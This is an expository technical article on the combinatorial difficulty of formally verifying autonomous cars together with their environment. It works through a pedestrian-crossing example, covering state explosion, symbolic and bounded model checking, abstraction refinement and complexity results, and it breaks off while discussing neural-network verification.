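# The combinatorial difficulty of verifying perception, planning and decision-making together with their environment

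## What has to be proved, and about what?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a machine or program meets its requirements in every situation they cover. Chip designers rely on it routinely, and software engineers use it to find bugs. Researchers are now trying to apply it to autonomous systems, which are machines such as self-driving cars, drones and robots that work out for themselves how to achieve the goals people give them. Whether such a machine behaves safely depends on its algorithms and on how the world around it responds, so a proof of safety has to cover the two together.

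Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, give the standard form of the question. A verification tool takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property P that the system should have. It returns YES if S satisfies P in E, and NO otherwise. The claim to prove is S ∥ E ⊨ P, where ∥ means that S and E run side by side and ⊨ means "satisfies". Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, applies nearly the same formula to a self-driving car, with traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings as the environment. She writes E down to make the assumptions about the environment explicit.

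Strictly speaking, the system is the set of algorithms that perceive, plan, decide and control. The environment is everything outside them that affects them or that they affect, including people, other vehicles, the weather, and even the car's own brakes and tyres. The system and environment form a closed loop, in which each step of one affects the next step of the other.

### A car, a crossing and a pedestrian

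A small example shows most of the difficulties. An automated car drives towards a crossing, where a pedestrian near the kerb may wait, cross, or keep walking along the pavement. The car's detector reports what it finds there, but the report may be wrong or late. The property to be proved is that the car is never on the crossing at the same time as a pedestrian.

Researchers have formalised this scene several times, not always with the same property. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) has a stricter rule that the car must always stop before the crossing when a pedestrian intends to cross. A car that clears the crossing just before the pedestrian steps out breaks this rule but satisfies the other one. The stricter rule also refers to an intention, which no sensor measures. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*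 (2020) describes trials with a real automated car, for which the researchers needed a measurable property. They chose a threshold of 2.5 metres between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The front bumper was 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so at that threshold the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead would be 0.4 metres from the bumper.

### Once around the loop

Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe the usual architecture of a self-driving car. Cameras, radar, lidar (a laser scanner) and positioning sensors take measurements. Perception software uses these to work out where the car is and what objects are near it. In more elaborate designs, it also predicts where those objects will go. A planner works at several levels, picking the route, making local decisions such as whether to stop at a crossing, and computing a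 trajectory that carries them out. A controller then converts the trajectory into commands for throttle, brake and steering. If a pedestrian sees the car slow down and steps off the kerb, the next camera image depends partly on what the car just did.

Because of this circularity, a correct planner and an accurate detector can still be unsafe together. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car starts 35 metres from a crosswalk at 11.7 metres per second (about 42 km/h), while a pedestrian 4 metres from the centre of the lane walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second. If neither changes speed, the pedestrian reaches the middle of the lane after 2.7 seconds and the car reaches the crosswalk after 3.0. To stop from speed v within distance d, a car must brake at v²/2d or harder. If the detector reports the pedestrian immediately, the car must brake at 2.0 m/s²,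 which is gentle. If the report comes one second late, the car must brake at 2.9 m/s², and if it comes two seconds late, at 5.9. After two and a half seconds the car would need 11.9 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. Even if the detector labels 99 images in 100 correctly and the planner is proved to stop in time for any pedestrian reported at 20 metres or more, the car can still hit someone, because neither guarantee limits how late the correct label may come.

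Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, quantify a mismatch of this kind. They divide the road into 65 cells and place a pedestrian on the pavement beside cell 57, so that the car has to stop at cell 56. The car can change its speed by only one unit per step. Its controller provably stops in the right cell if the detector's reports are correct. But the detector reports a real pedestrian correctly in only 10 looks out of 15. In 2 it reports some other object and in 3 an empty pavement. A car that starts at speed 10 has to slow down at each of its ten steps. A report of "object" also slows it, so it needs nine reports of either "pedestrian" or "object" and then a correct one at the last step. The probability of stopping in the right cell is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about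 0.09. (The paper prints 0.895, a decimal-point error.) If the detector were right 99 times in 100, with its errors split evenly between the two wrong labels, the car would still fail to stop there about once in twenty approaches by the same formula. The formula assumes that each look is independent of the last, which may not hold for real detectors.

Something like the late report happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car under automated control killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Fortune (2018), reporting the preliminary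 findings, said the system labelled her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. The trade outlet Smart Cities Dive reported that the changing labels left the software unable to predict where she was going, and that it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. At its initial speed of 45 mph, the car would travel about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds and about 24 metres in 1.2 seconds.

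The crash was only partly a case of software parts failing to fit together. The design ruled out emergency braking and relied on a human operator to intervene. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's safety culture as one of the contributing factors. In the terms of the standard question, the design assumed that E included an attentive operator, which was false that night. The pedestrian also crossed where there was no crosswalk, so even a valid proof of the crossing property would not have covered her.

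Parts can also clash when every sensor reading is right. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a car with a planner that produces a path, a steering controller that turns the wheels only slowly at low speed, to protect the steering gear, and a safety system that brakes hard when the car strays from its path near an obstacle. Each part is easy to build and sensible on its own. But when the car has to merge into traffic through a tight turn, facing a concrete barrier, it accelerates from low speed, cannot steer quickly enough to follow the path, and drifts towards the barrier. The safety system then brakes, which tightens the limit on steering further, and the car can end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Later analysis traced the behaviour to an unfortunate choice of certain parameters and found no inherent flaw in the software design. An engineer who checked each part separately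 would have had no reason to question those parameters.

### States and properties

A *state* is a complete description of the closed loop at one moment, sufficient to determine what can happen next. For the crossing, it includes the car's position and speed, the pedestrian's position and activity, the detector's latest report and whatever the planner has in memory. A *transition* is a step from one state to a possible next one. A state can have several successors, such as one in which the pedestrian waits and another in which the pedestrian goes. A state is *reachable* if some sequence of transitions leads to it from a permitted starting state. A proof has to cover only the reachable states, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of parts in the model.

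A *safety property* requires that nothing bad ever happens. The crossing property is an example. In temporal logic, the usual notation for such requirements, it is written □¬(car on crossing ∧ pedestrian on crossing), where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that a waiting car eventually drives on once the crossing stays clear. A safety property is violated by a finite run, here one that ends with car and pedestrian both on the crossing. Violating a liveness property takes an endless run in which the good event never happens, so in a finite model the tool searches for a cycle that the run can repeat forever.

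A car can satisfy a safety requirement by never moving, so Badithela and colleagues add a rule that the car must not stop at the crossing when there is no pedestrian. They found that a detector tuned to miss fewer pedestrians, but with more false alarms, made the car more likely to stop both when it should and when it should not.

### What an answer looks like

*Model checking* automatically searches all reachable states of a model for a violation of a property. In the version that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe, the tool compares the set of behaviours the model allows with the set that break the property. If the two sets share no behaviours, the property holds. Any behaviour in both is a counterexample, a step-by-step trace from a starting state to the failure.

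*Theorem proving* derives the property from a description of the model by rules of logic, usually with a person guiding the software. A common approach is to find a condition that holds at the start, that every transition preserves, and that implies the property. For a car at distance d from the crossing, with speed v and dependable braking b, a natural candidate is v² ≤ 2bd, which means the car can still stop in time. This inequality covers infinitely many positions and speeds, but somebody has to find it and then prove that the planner never violates it.

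A result from either method holds only for the E it was given. *Environment Modeling During Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen and Jiang, 2021) demonstrates this with a car at a crossing with traffic lights. The car is deliberately faulty. It drives whenever its own light is green and ignores pedestrians. If the pedestrian starts only on green and crosses in one to four seconds, the property holds, so the faulty car passes. If the pedestrian may cross on red, the model checker returns the expected counterexample, in which the car is already crossing on its green light when the pedestrian steps out.

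They then let the law-abiding pedestrian take anything from zero to ten seconds to cross. The result is an *over-approximation*, a simplified model that allows every behaviour of the original and some extra ones. A safety proof for the looser model also holds for the original, because removing behaviours cannot create a violation. A counterexample has to be checked, because it may depend on the extra behaviours. In the one they found, the pedestrian starts crossing on green and is still walking when the lights change, and the car sets off and hits them. Many people need more than four seconds to cross a road, so this failure can happen in reality, and the narrower model had excluded it. If the trace had depended on somebody crossing in zero seconds, it would have been a *spurious counterexample*, a violation that could not occur in reality.

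A spurious counterexample blocks the proof until somebody refines the model and reruns the check, but it does not reveal a fault in the car. A tool may also run out of memory or time, and for some kinds of model no algorithm can guarantee an answer in every case. None of these outcomes is evidence that the car is safe. A YES, by contrast, sometimes comes with a certificate, a record of the proof that others can check.

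### The model and the car

Mathematical proofs apply to models of a system. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the engineering society IEEE, notes that formally verifying the system itself may be impossible for many complex systems. Engineers then verify a model that keeps the characteristics relevant to the requirements, and whether the built machine behaves like the model is a separate question.

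Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe how this question faced the team behind Alice, a self-driving car that the California Institute of Technology built for a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Alice's low-level driving program took commands from its path-following software and from the organisers, who could order the car to pause, run or shut down. The team modelled this logic in Spin, a model checker, and stated seven properties. One was that a pause command to a car still in service eventually puts it in the paused state. Spin found a counterexample in which the program's state did not change as required when a command arrived. The team then added three assumptions: the program runs at least once for every command, it works through each cycle with the command it read at the start, and every command eventually arrives. With these assumptions, Spin verified all seven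 properties.

The program did not meet the assumptions if it only sampled the current command at the start of each cycle. If the organisers sent "pause" in the middle of a cycle and "run" immediately afterwards, the program would never process the pause, and the car would not stop. The proof about the model became useful for the car only after the engineers rewrote the code to put every command in a queue and handle them one by one.

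Testing avoids this gap, at least when it uses the real vehicle, because the sensors, delays and tyres are real. But each test covers only one run. In the trials of *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, three numbers describe the pedestrian: how long she waits before starting, how far she walks before hesitating, and how long she hesitates. Each run tries one of infinitely many combinations, none of which includes a pedestrian who turns back. Statistics do not easily make up for the untested cases. Leahy and colleagues consider a requirement of less than one accident per million hours of driving, and point out that collecting enough real-world data to check it directly would mean operating unverified cars for a long time.

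Simulation makes it practical for a computer to search many runs for failures. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, the search could vary a pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors, and it found an acceleration that brings the pedestrian into the street just as the car passes. That run is a counterexample for the simulated car. If the search had found no failure, it would not have proved that none exists, because the computer might not have tried the run that fails. Seshia and colleagues nevertheless count simulation-based searches as formal verification if they start from a formal property, so a "formally verified" car has not necessarily had all its behaviours checked.

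## What would a complete search have to cover, and how large does it get?

A model checker can cover every behaviour of the closed loop only if each state includes everything that affects what can happen next, which for a car approaching a crossing means many variables.

| A state must contain | What goes wrong in a proof without it |
|---|---|
| Positions and speeds | To stop within 20 metres, a car doing 5 m/s must brake at 0.6 m/s² and a car doing 15 m/s at 5.6 m/s². A model without speeds cannot tell these cars apart. |
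| Other people and their intentions | Two pedestrians stand at the same spot on the kerb, and only one is about to cross. A model that treats both as waiting misses the collision. |
| Weather and occlusion | Fog makes the detector miss a pedestrian many times in a row, or a parked van hides her until she steps out. The model contains neither event. |
| Sensor errors | The real planner reacts to the detector's report, but the modelled planner reacts to the pedestrian herself. The proof covers a car with perfect sight. |
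| The tracker's memory | Tracking software often needs several detections before it reports a person. The model reports her at the first one, which is too early. |
| The planner's mode and stored plan | One car has decided to stop and another to drive on, at the same position and speed. A single rule for both is wrong about one of them. |
| Message timing | The model delivers every report at once, so it excludes a collision caused by a correct report that comes two seconds late. |
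| Faults | A camera freezes and keeps sending its last picture of an empty road. In the model, every camera works. |

An engineer can sometimes safely leave a quantity out of a model by letting its effects vary freely. For example, a model that omits pedestrians' intentions but allows any pedestrian to step out at any moment is an over-approximation, so a safety proof for it also covers real pedestrians. But such a proof may not exist, because in that model no car could safely pass an occupied pavement at normal speed. Planners can have the same problem. *Planning and Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and Rus, 2018) describes the "freezing-robot problem", in which a robot in a crowd stops because every action looks too dangerous. An omission makes a proof wrong when it fixes the missing quantity at a convenient value, such as zero delay or clear weather.

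Weather needs its own variable in the state because it correlates errors. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of looks. If the misses are independent, five in a row happen once in 100,000 sequences. Now suppose fog is present in a fifth of sequences, and the detector misses half of its looks in fog and none otherwise. It still misses 10% overall, but five misses in a row now happen about once in 160 sequences.

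*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) includes some of this dependence in a model of emergency braking. A simulated car approaches a stationary obstacle and uses a neural network to detect it. The chance of a detection depends on the distance and on the last three results, because weather and similar viewpoints make consecutive results alike. The car acts on a detection only if at least two of the last three results were detections. The model therefore has to store three past results, which have 2³ = 8 combinations. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) represents the conditions directly, with a separate perception model for each one.

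The search state also has to include both the true state and the car's estimate of it. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), the sensor turns the true state s and the environmental conditions e at time t into an observation, o = g(s, e), and the perception software turns the observation into an estimate, ŝ = h(o). The controller acts on ŝ, but its commands change s. A proof therefore has to cover both the true and the estimated trajectory of each run.

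Intentions can add even more states to the search, because the planner may store a *belief* about them, meaning a probability for each possible intention. If it records the probabilities of three intentions in steps of 10%, there are 66 possible beliefs about each pedestrian. According to Schwarting and colleagues, even fairly small planning problems with hidden variables take minutes to hours to solve approximately in advance, while a car in traffic may have to update its decision every 100 milliseconds.

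### The crossing in numbers

Even a coarse model that leaves out most of the table gets large. In one such model, the car has 100 positions, 20 speeds and 4 planner modes, or 8,000 states. Each pedestrian has 20 positions, 3 intentions (wait, cross, or walk on along the pavement) and 3 possible detector reports (pedestrian, other object, or nothing), or 180 states. The last column assumes a computer that checks a million states per second.

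| Pedestrians | Combined states | Time to visit them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 million | 1.4 seconds |
| 2 | 259.2 million | 4.3 minutes |
| 3 | 46.7 billion | 13 hours |
| 4 | 8.4 × 10¹² | 97 days |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 48 years |

Each extra pedestrian multiplies the total by 180. Adding three kinds of weather, four possible message delays and a camera that either works or does not would multiply every row by 24.

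The property forbids the car and a pedestrian from being on the crossing at the same time. To determine whether that can happen, the tool has to build the product of their state spaces, because neither the car's states nor the pedestrians' states are enough on their own. Checking the parts separately would involve far fewer states, 8,000 for the car and 180 for each of five pedestrians, or 8,900 in all.

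Cleaveland and colleagues use a standard definition of the product of two parts. Each state of the product pairs one state from each part. The parts take shared actions together, and when one part takes an action that the other doesn't have, the other stays in its current state. In their braking model, the car and the perception system share three kinds of action: "detected", "not detected" and the current distance. The distance sets the chance of a detection. The result determines how hard the car brakes, which leads to a new distance and speed.

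Checking the car with one pedestrian at a time would take less computation. Five such searches cover 7.2 million states, but they miss failures that require two pedestrians. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who then stays on the kerb. A second pedestrian takes the slowing as a signal to cross and steps out just as the car speeds up again. Neither pedestrian's separate search would find this failure, because the first never steps out and the car never slows for the second. Proofs by parts can still work if explicit assumptions stand in for whatever each part leaves out, but somebody has to find and justify them.

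The size of the product is an upper limit, because some combinations never occur. A car in "stopped" mode, for example, cannot be moving. For decision software, the reachable part can be tiny. *BehaVerify* (2026) describes a tool for checking behaviour trees, which organise a robot's decisions into branching conditions and actions. On a test tree with 263 nodes, a direct translation has about 2 × 10⁶⁸ possible states, of which only about 74,000 are reachable. Checking one property still took 53 seconds. A more compact translation, called fastforwarding, reduced the total to about 1,000 states and the time to 0.11 seconds. On the next larger tree, with 519 nodes, the direct translation exceeded the five-minute limit, while the compact one took 0.24 seconds.

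The possible states of a group of pedestrians are harder to compress than those of a program. A program largely determines its own next step, so it can reach few of its possible combinations of states. If five people move independently and each could be in any of 180 states at a given moment, all 180⁵ combinations are reachable. A compact model of the decision logic also does not remove perception errors. In a closed-loop test with a neural network, the *BehaVerify* tool could verify the property only for a network with perfect accuracy.

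### States and histories

The number of possible histories grows even faster than the number of states. If a pedestrian can move in 3 ways at each step and the detector can give 3 different reports, each step has 9 possible combinations. Ten steps then have 9¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 3.5 billion. Testing every sequence would take that many runs for one pedestrian and one starting position of the car.

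A model checker avoids this by recording the states it has visited. If two histories lead to the same state, everything that can follow is the same, so the checker explores that state only once. With one pedestrian, it never has to visit more than 1.44 million states, however long the drive.

But this saving depends on the car storing little about the past. If the tracker stores the last ten reports instead of only the latest, those reports have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations, and the state space for one pedestrian grows from 1.44 million states to about 28 billion. Better tracking usually needs more memory, so improving the tracker may also make the proof harder.

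### Continuous motion

Real distances and speeds vary continuously, so a tool that lists states has to divide their ranges into intervals. Dividing each of d quantities into k intervals gives a grid of kᵈ cells. At 100 intervals each, the car's distance and speed alone need 10⁴ cells. A pedestrian who can move in any direction adds four quantities, two for position and two for velocity, for a total of 10¹² cells. With five such pedestrians, there are 22 quantities and 10⁴⁴ cells. Halving the width of every interval would multiply the number of cells by 2²², or about four million.

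A coarser grid has fewer cells but allows more impossible behaviour. Suppose a car travels at between 10 and 11 m/s, the model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, and distance cells are one metre long. The car covers between 1.0 and 1.1 metres per step, so if it starts between 30 and 31 metres from the crossing, it will be between 28.9 and 30 metres away after one step. It may have moved one cell or two, and the model has to allow both. Because the model does not record where in the cell the car is, it allows both again at every later step. After ten steps the modelled car may have covered 20 metres, although the real car can cover at most 11. A collision found this way may well be spurious. With 10-centimetre cells, the modelled car also covers at most 11 metres, but the grid needs ten times as many distance cells.

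Cleaveland and colleagues built their braking model on such a grid. For each cell of distances and speeds, they calculated where the car could be after one step and added a transition to every cell that this region touched. The model checker then had to work through the random detections and also find the worst choice among these transitions. A rule that makes one choice in every state is called a *scheduler*, and even a very small version of the model, with the car starting 9 metres from the obstacle at 1.2 m/s, had 11,664 of them.

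### Other people's decisions

Predicting how others will respond causes similar growth in planning. Schwarting and colleagues explain that every agent's actions affect all the others, so the number of interactions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of n agents has 3 possible actions at every stage, a planner looking T stages ahead has to consider 3ⁿᵀ combinations. Over five stages, that is 59,049 combinations for a car and one pedestrian, and about 2 × 10¹⁴ for a car and five pedestrians.

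Planners often use simplifying assumptions to limit computation. Schwarting and colleagues describe a method in which the vehicles in front dominate the choices of those behind, so computation grows only with the square of the number of agents. Another method arranges the vehicles in a chain of leaders and followers, which makes computation grow linearly, and it handled more than 30 vehicles in real time. However, a full decision tree did better than the chain on average speed and the number of violated constraints.

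A proof cannot simply adopt these assumptions. A planner may ignore how the car behind will react, but that car can still hit the vehicle the planner controls. The model of the environment has to include the car behind, or the proof has to state how that car is expected to drive.

### Decision diagrams

Researchers have developed several ways to cover a large state space without visiting its states one by one. None helps in every case, and complexity theory limits what any general method can achieve.

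A short description can cover a very large set of states. For example, "the car is in stopping mode" covers 2,000 of the car's states. One approach that uses this is *symbolic model checking*, in which the tool writes each state as a string of bits and describes a set of states by a logical formula that is true for exactly those states. It usually stores the formula as a *binary decision diagram*, a kind of flowchart that tests one bit at a time, ends in yes or no, and stores identical branches only once.

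The tool starts with a diagram that represents the set of starting states. In one operation it computes a diagram of all their successors, and adds these to the set. It repeats this until the set stops growing, then checks whether the set contains a violation. For a given order of tests, every set has exactly one diagram, so the tool can detect immediately when nothing has changed.

Burch, Clarke and colleagues announced in the title of their 1990 paper, *Symbolic model checking*, that they had reached 10²⁰ states. In the 1992 journal version, they checked simple processor circuits that read two numbers from memory, combine them and write back the result. With 8-bit numbers, the diagram of all possible transitions needed 42,000 nodes, and the check took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time. With 12-bit numbers, the circuit had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states, but the number of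 nodes grew only linearly with the number of bits.

The method worked so well because the circuits treat every bit position in nearly the same way and pass only a few signals from one position to the next. Burch and colleagues warn that a multiplication would quickly make the diagrams unmanageable, because too much information has to pass between positions. Driving software multiplies constantly, since stopping distance depends on the square of the speed and a neural network may do millions of multiplications for each picture. With only 20 speeds, a small table can replace the squaring, but a table that replaced the network would be too large to be practical.

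The size of the diagram also depends on the order in which it tests the bits. Suppose each pedestrian has one bit for whether they are on the crossing and another for whether the detector missed them, and the diagram represents the states in which at least one pedestrian is on the crossing and missed. If it tests each pedestrian's two bits together, it needs 12 nodes for five pedestrians and 62 for 30. If it tests all the position bits before any of the detector bits, it has to keep track of every position, and needs 64 nodes for five pedestrians and about two billion for 30. A good order is easy to find here because each detector bit concerns only one pedestrian. It is harder to find if the planner compares all the pedestrians with one another, for example to predict who will reach the crossing first.

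### Searching a fixed number of steps

Biere (2003) surveys *bounded model checking*, which avoids decision diagrams because they can grow exponentially and exhaust the computer's memory. The tool chooses a number of steps k and writes a single formula for all runs of that length:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ))

Here I means "is a starting state", T means "can be followed by" and B means "violates the property". The tool then passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. If the solver finds such values, they describe each step of a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, no violation can happen within k steps, and the tool can try a larger k.

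The formula can be small even when the state space is huge. Thirteen bits can encode the car's 8,000 states and eight bits can encode each pedestrian's 180, so the crossing with five pedestrians needs 53 bits per step. A ten-second approach with ten decisions per second needs about 5,400 bits, plus extra variables for the rules of motion. The solver does not have to list 10¹⁵ states, but it may still take exponentially long.

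The limit on the number of steps is a weakness for a car that drives all day. One hour at ten decisions per second is 36,000 steps, and a search of the first 100 does not rule out a failure at step 101. A large enough limit does no harm in some scenes, such as the braking model of Cleaveland and colleagues, where the car always stops or collides eventually. Runs in that model have a maximum length, so a bounded search could cover them in full. At a busy crossing, new pedestrians keep arriving, so runs have no maximum length.

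### Redundant orders and interchangeable people

Some of the growth comes from events whose order makes no difference. Suppose five pedestrians each take one step, and the model lets them move one at a time in any order. The 120 possible orders together pass through 32 different states, but all lead to the same final state. *Partial-order reduction* detects that the steps do not affect one another and follows only one order, which passes through six states.

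Burch and colleagues point out that this removes only the growth caused by interleaving. It does not help with synchronous machines, in which all parts move on the same clock tick, and many driving models work this way. Even where events do interleave, their order often matters to the car. A picture taken before a pedestrian steps off the kerb differs from one taken afterwards, so the planner may respond differently. The order of commands can matter too. A car that receives "pause" and then "run" ends up moving, but the reverse order stops it.

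*Formal Analysis of Networked PLC Controllers Interacting with Physical Environments* (2025) covers networks of industrial controllers together with the physical processes they control. State-space reduction shortened the search in every benchmark, and it helped more when the controllers explicitly exchanged messages. Without the reduction, the search timed out on three of the models.

*Symmetry reduction* treats states as equivalent if rearranging identical parts turns one into the other. If five pedestrians follow the same rules, it does not matter whether Anna is on the crossing and Ben on the kerb or the other way round. Five people can be rearranged in 120 ways, so symmetry can shrink the state space by at most a factor of 120. For the crossing the actual factor is about 114, because swapping two pedestrians in the same condition changes nothing. About 1.3 × 10¹³ states remain. A sixth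 pedestrian would multiply the number of states before reduction by 180 but raise the maximum saving only sixfold.

Real pedestrians are not identical, either. If adults and children walk at different speeds, the maximum factor for three adults and two children is 12 instead of 120. A parked van that hides one person from the camera also breaks the symmetry. The way the software settles ties can break it too. Cleaveland and colleagues also study a controller that fills several water tanks. If two tanks appear equally low, it fills the one with the lower number first. A tracker that settles ties by the number it gave each pedestrian would break the symmetry in the same way.

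### Adding detail only where the proof needs it

*Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* starts with a coarse model and refines it step by step. For the crossing, the tool might distinguish only "near" from "far" and ignore the car's speed. It would soon find a collision in which a pedestrian steps out while the car is far away, and the car brakes but still reaches the crossing. The tool then replays this run in the detailed model. If the run is possible there too, the failure is real, at least in that model. If some step is impossible, the tool looks for states that the coarse model wrongly merged. Here it could divide "far" into states from which the car can still stop, with v² ≤ 2bd, and states from which it cannot, and then search again. If all goes well, a few such distinctions replace thousands of combinations of position and speed.

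Perception makes the replay difficult. Suppose the collision happens only if the detector misses a pedestrian in 20 consecutive pictures. Checking whether that is possible requires a model of which pictures the camera could take in that street and what the neural network would do with them. Nobody has an exact model of how a street turns into pictures, so the tool may be unable to determine whether the failure is spurious. Researchers often replace the camera and network with a small model of what the detector might report, but then the replay shows only what that model allows. Continuous motion also makes the replay harder, because a tool can keep dividing distances and speeds into smaller intervals without ever finishing.

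### Using knowledge about what is safer

A car is usually safer when it is slower and farther from an obstacle. General methods do not use this fact, but Cleaveland and colleagues use it to simplify their braking model. If a grid cell has transitions to two cells, and the car in one is at least as far from the obstacle and no faster than in the other, they delete the transition to that safer cell. Their assumption, *monotonic safety*, is that under every worst-case scheduler the car is at least as likely to avoid a collision from the safer cell as from the other. They prove that the deletions do not change the worst-case probability of safety, provided that this assumption holds wherever they delete a transition and that every run eventually ends.

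To build the perception part, they simulated 500 approaches and recorded 180,500 detection results at known distances. They also ran 300 simulations of the complete braking system from 160 metres at 20 m/s, and 20 ended in a crash. Trimming the models made model checking about ten times faster and gave similar results. The trimmed models also predicted a higher risk of collision than the simulations showed, as a conservative model should. For the water tanks, some of the original models took more than an hour to check, and trimming made checking up to 100 times faster.

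But monotonic safety does not always hold. Cleaveland and colleagues give an example in which a car travels at 11 m/s, makes one decision per second and brakes at 10 m/s² whenever it detects an obstacle. The probability of detection rises steadily from zero at 20 metres to one at zero metres. A car that starts 13 metres away stops safely with probability 0.315, but one that starts 14 metres away does so with probability only 0.2955. In both cases the car can stop in time only if it detects the obstacle on its first look, which is less likely from 14 metres.

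The researchers then tested the assumption on the small braking model under all 11,664 schedulers. Trimming relied on 17 comparisons between states. In 15 of them, the supposedly safer state was at least as safe under every scheduler, but in the other two this was true under only 50% and 66% of schedulers. Trimming lowered the computed worst-case collision probability from 1.4% to 1.0%, so it understated the risk. Cleaveland and colleagues think the two exceptions probably lie close to the points where the controller switches between levels of braking. An engineer could keep all the transitions near those points, but would still have to prove the assumption everywhere else, and a planner with more modes has more such points to check.

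## Is the difficulty built into the problem, or only into present tools?

Part of the difficulty is built into the problem. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a task needs, has a hardness result for every part of the loop. These worst-case results show that every general method fails on some inputs, but not that a particular car's software is one of those inputs.

### Classes of difficulty

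Theorists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³.

NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, if the problem is whether some combination of values makes a logical formula true, the evidence is a combination that does, which may be much harder to find than to check. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A machine with n bits of memory can pass through 2ⁿ configurations before it repeats one, so it may run for exponentially long. Doubly exponential time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and has 309 digits for n = 10. A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however much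 time and memory it uses.

A problem is *complete* for NP or PSPACE if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. Nobody has proved that such problems need more than polynomial time, although nearly all theorists believe they do. The doubly exponential and undecidability results do not depend on that assumption.

### A short description of a huge graph

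Reachability is easy to check when the input is an explicit list of states and transitions. The tool visits each state once and follows each transition once, so the time grows linearly with the length of the list. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe driving planners that start as a single state machine with fewer than five states. As engineers deal with awkward cases found in testing, the planner may grow to three interacting machines with more than 20 states each. Such a planner is almost impossible for people to analyse, but a model checker can easily handle its 8,000 or so combinations of states.

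Engineers describe the components of the whole loop and have the tool combine them, rather than writing out the list of states. Reachability is PSPACE-complete in the size of that much shorter description. Kozen (1977) proved this in *Lower Bounds for Natural Proof Systems* for an equivalent question, whether several finite machines all accept some common sequence of inputs.

The proof builds a computer out of small components. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a head that moves along a tape of cells, reading and rewriting one symbol at a time according to its current control state. If the machine uses only n cells, each cell can become one component, which stores the cell's symbol and, if the head is there, the control state. When the machine rewrites cell i and moves right, components i and i + 1 take a shared action. Component i changes its symbol and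 gives up the head, and component i + 1 receives the head with the new control state. All other components stay unchanged. The machine accepts its input exactly if the product can reach a state in which some component has the head in the accepting control state.

With two symbols and ten control states, each component has 22 states. Fifty components have 1,100 states in total, but the machine they simulate can have about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ configurations. A tool that always decided reachability quickly could therefore be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, including every problem in NP.

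Reachability also needs only polynomial memory, by a method Savitch published in 1970. To check whether state t is reachable from state s within 2ᵏ steps, the tool tries every halfway state and runs the same check on each half. It stores only one chain of nested checks at a time, so about a kilobyte would be enough for the crossing with five pedestrians. But because it discards all other results, it repeats much of its work and would take vastly longer than the 48 years needed by a search that records visited states.

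### Counterexamples that take years

A simple counter shows how long the shortest counterexample can be. It consists of n components, each storing one bit that starts at 0. The action for bit i turns that bit from 0 to 1 and all lower bits from 1 to 0. With three bits, the product passes through 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. If 111 violates the property, the only counterexample has seven steps. With n bits, it has 2ⁿ − 1 steps. A 40-bit counter that advances ten times a second needs about 3,500 years to reach its last state, so neither a road test nor a bounded search of practical length would reach it.

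Real software has failed in a similar way. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power of Boeing 787s at regular intervals, because after 248 days of continuous power a software counter in the generator control units would overflow and the aircraft could lose all its AC power. The 248-day figure is consistent with a counter that advances 100 times a second and overflows at 2³¹. If so, the shortest counterexample has more than two billion steps.

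But an engineer who looks at that counter alone can find the fault in minutes, because the counter's value depends only on time. A long counterexample is hard to find only if there is no shortcut to it, and the worst-case results show only that some products have no shortcut.

### Perception: neural networks

Many neural networks consist of ReLU neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the neuron is "on") or 0 if it is not (the neuron is "off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function, which a tool can check quickly. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

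In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) asked whether any input that meets given linear constraints makes a ReLU network produce an output that meets a second set of linear constraints. If the output constraints describe a violation, such an input is a counterexample. Katz and colleagues claimed that this problem is NP-complete and showed how to turn a logical formula into a network.

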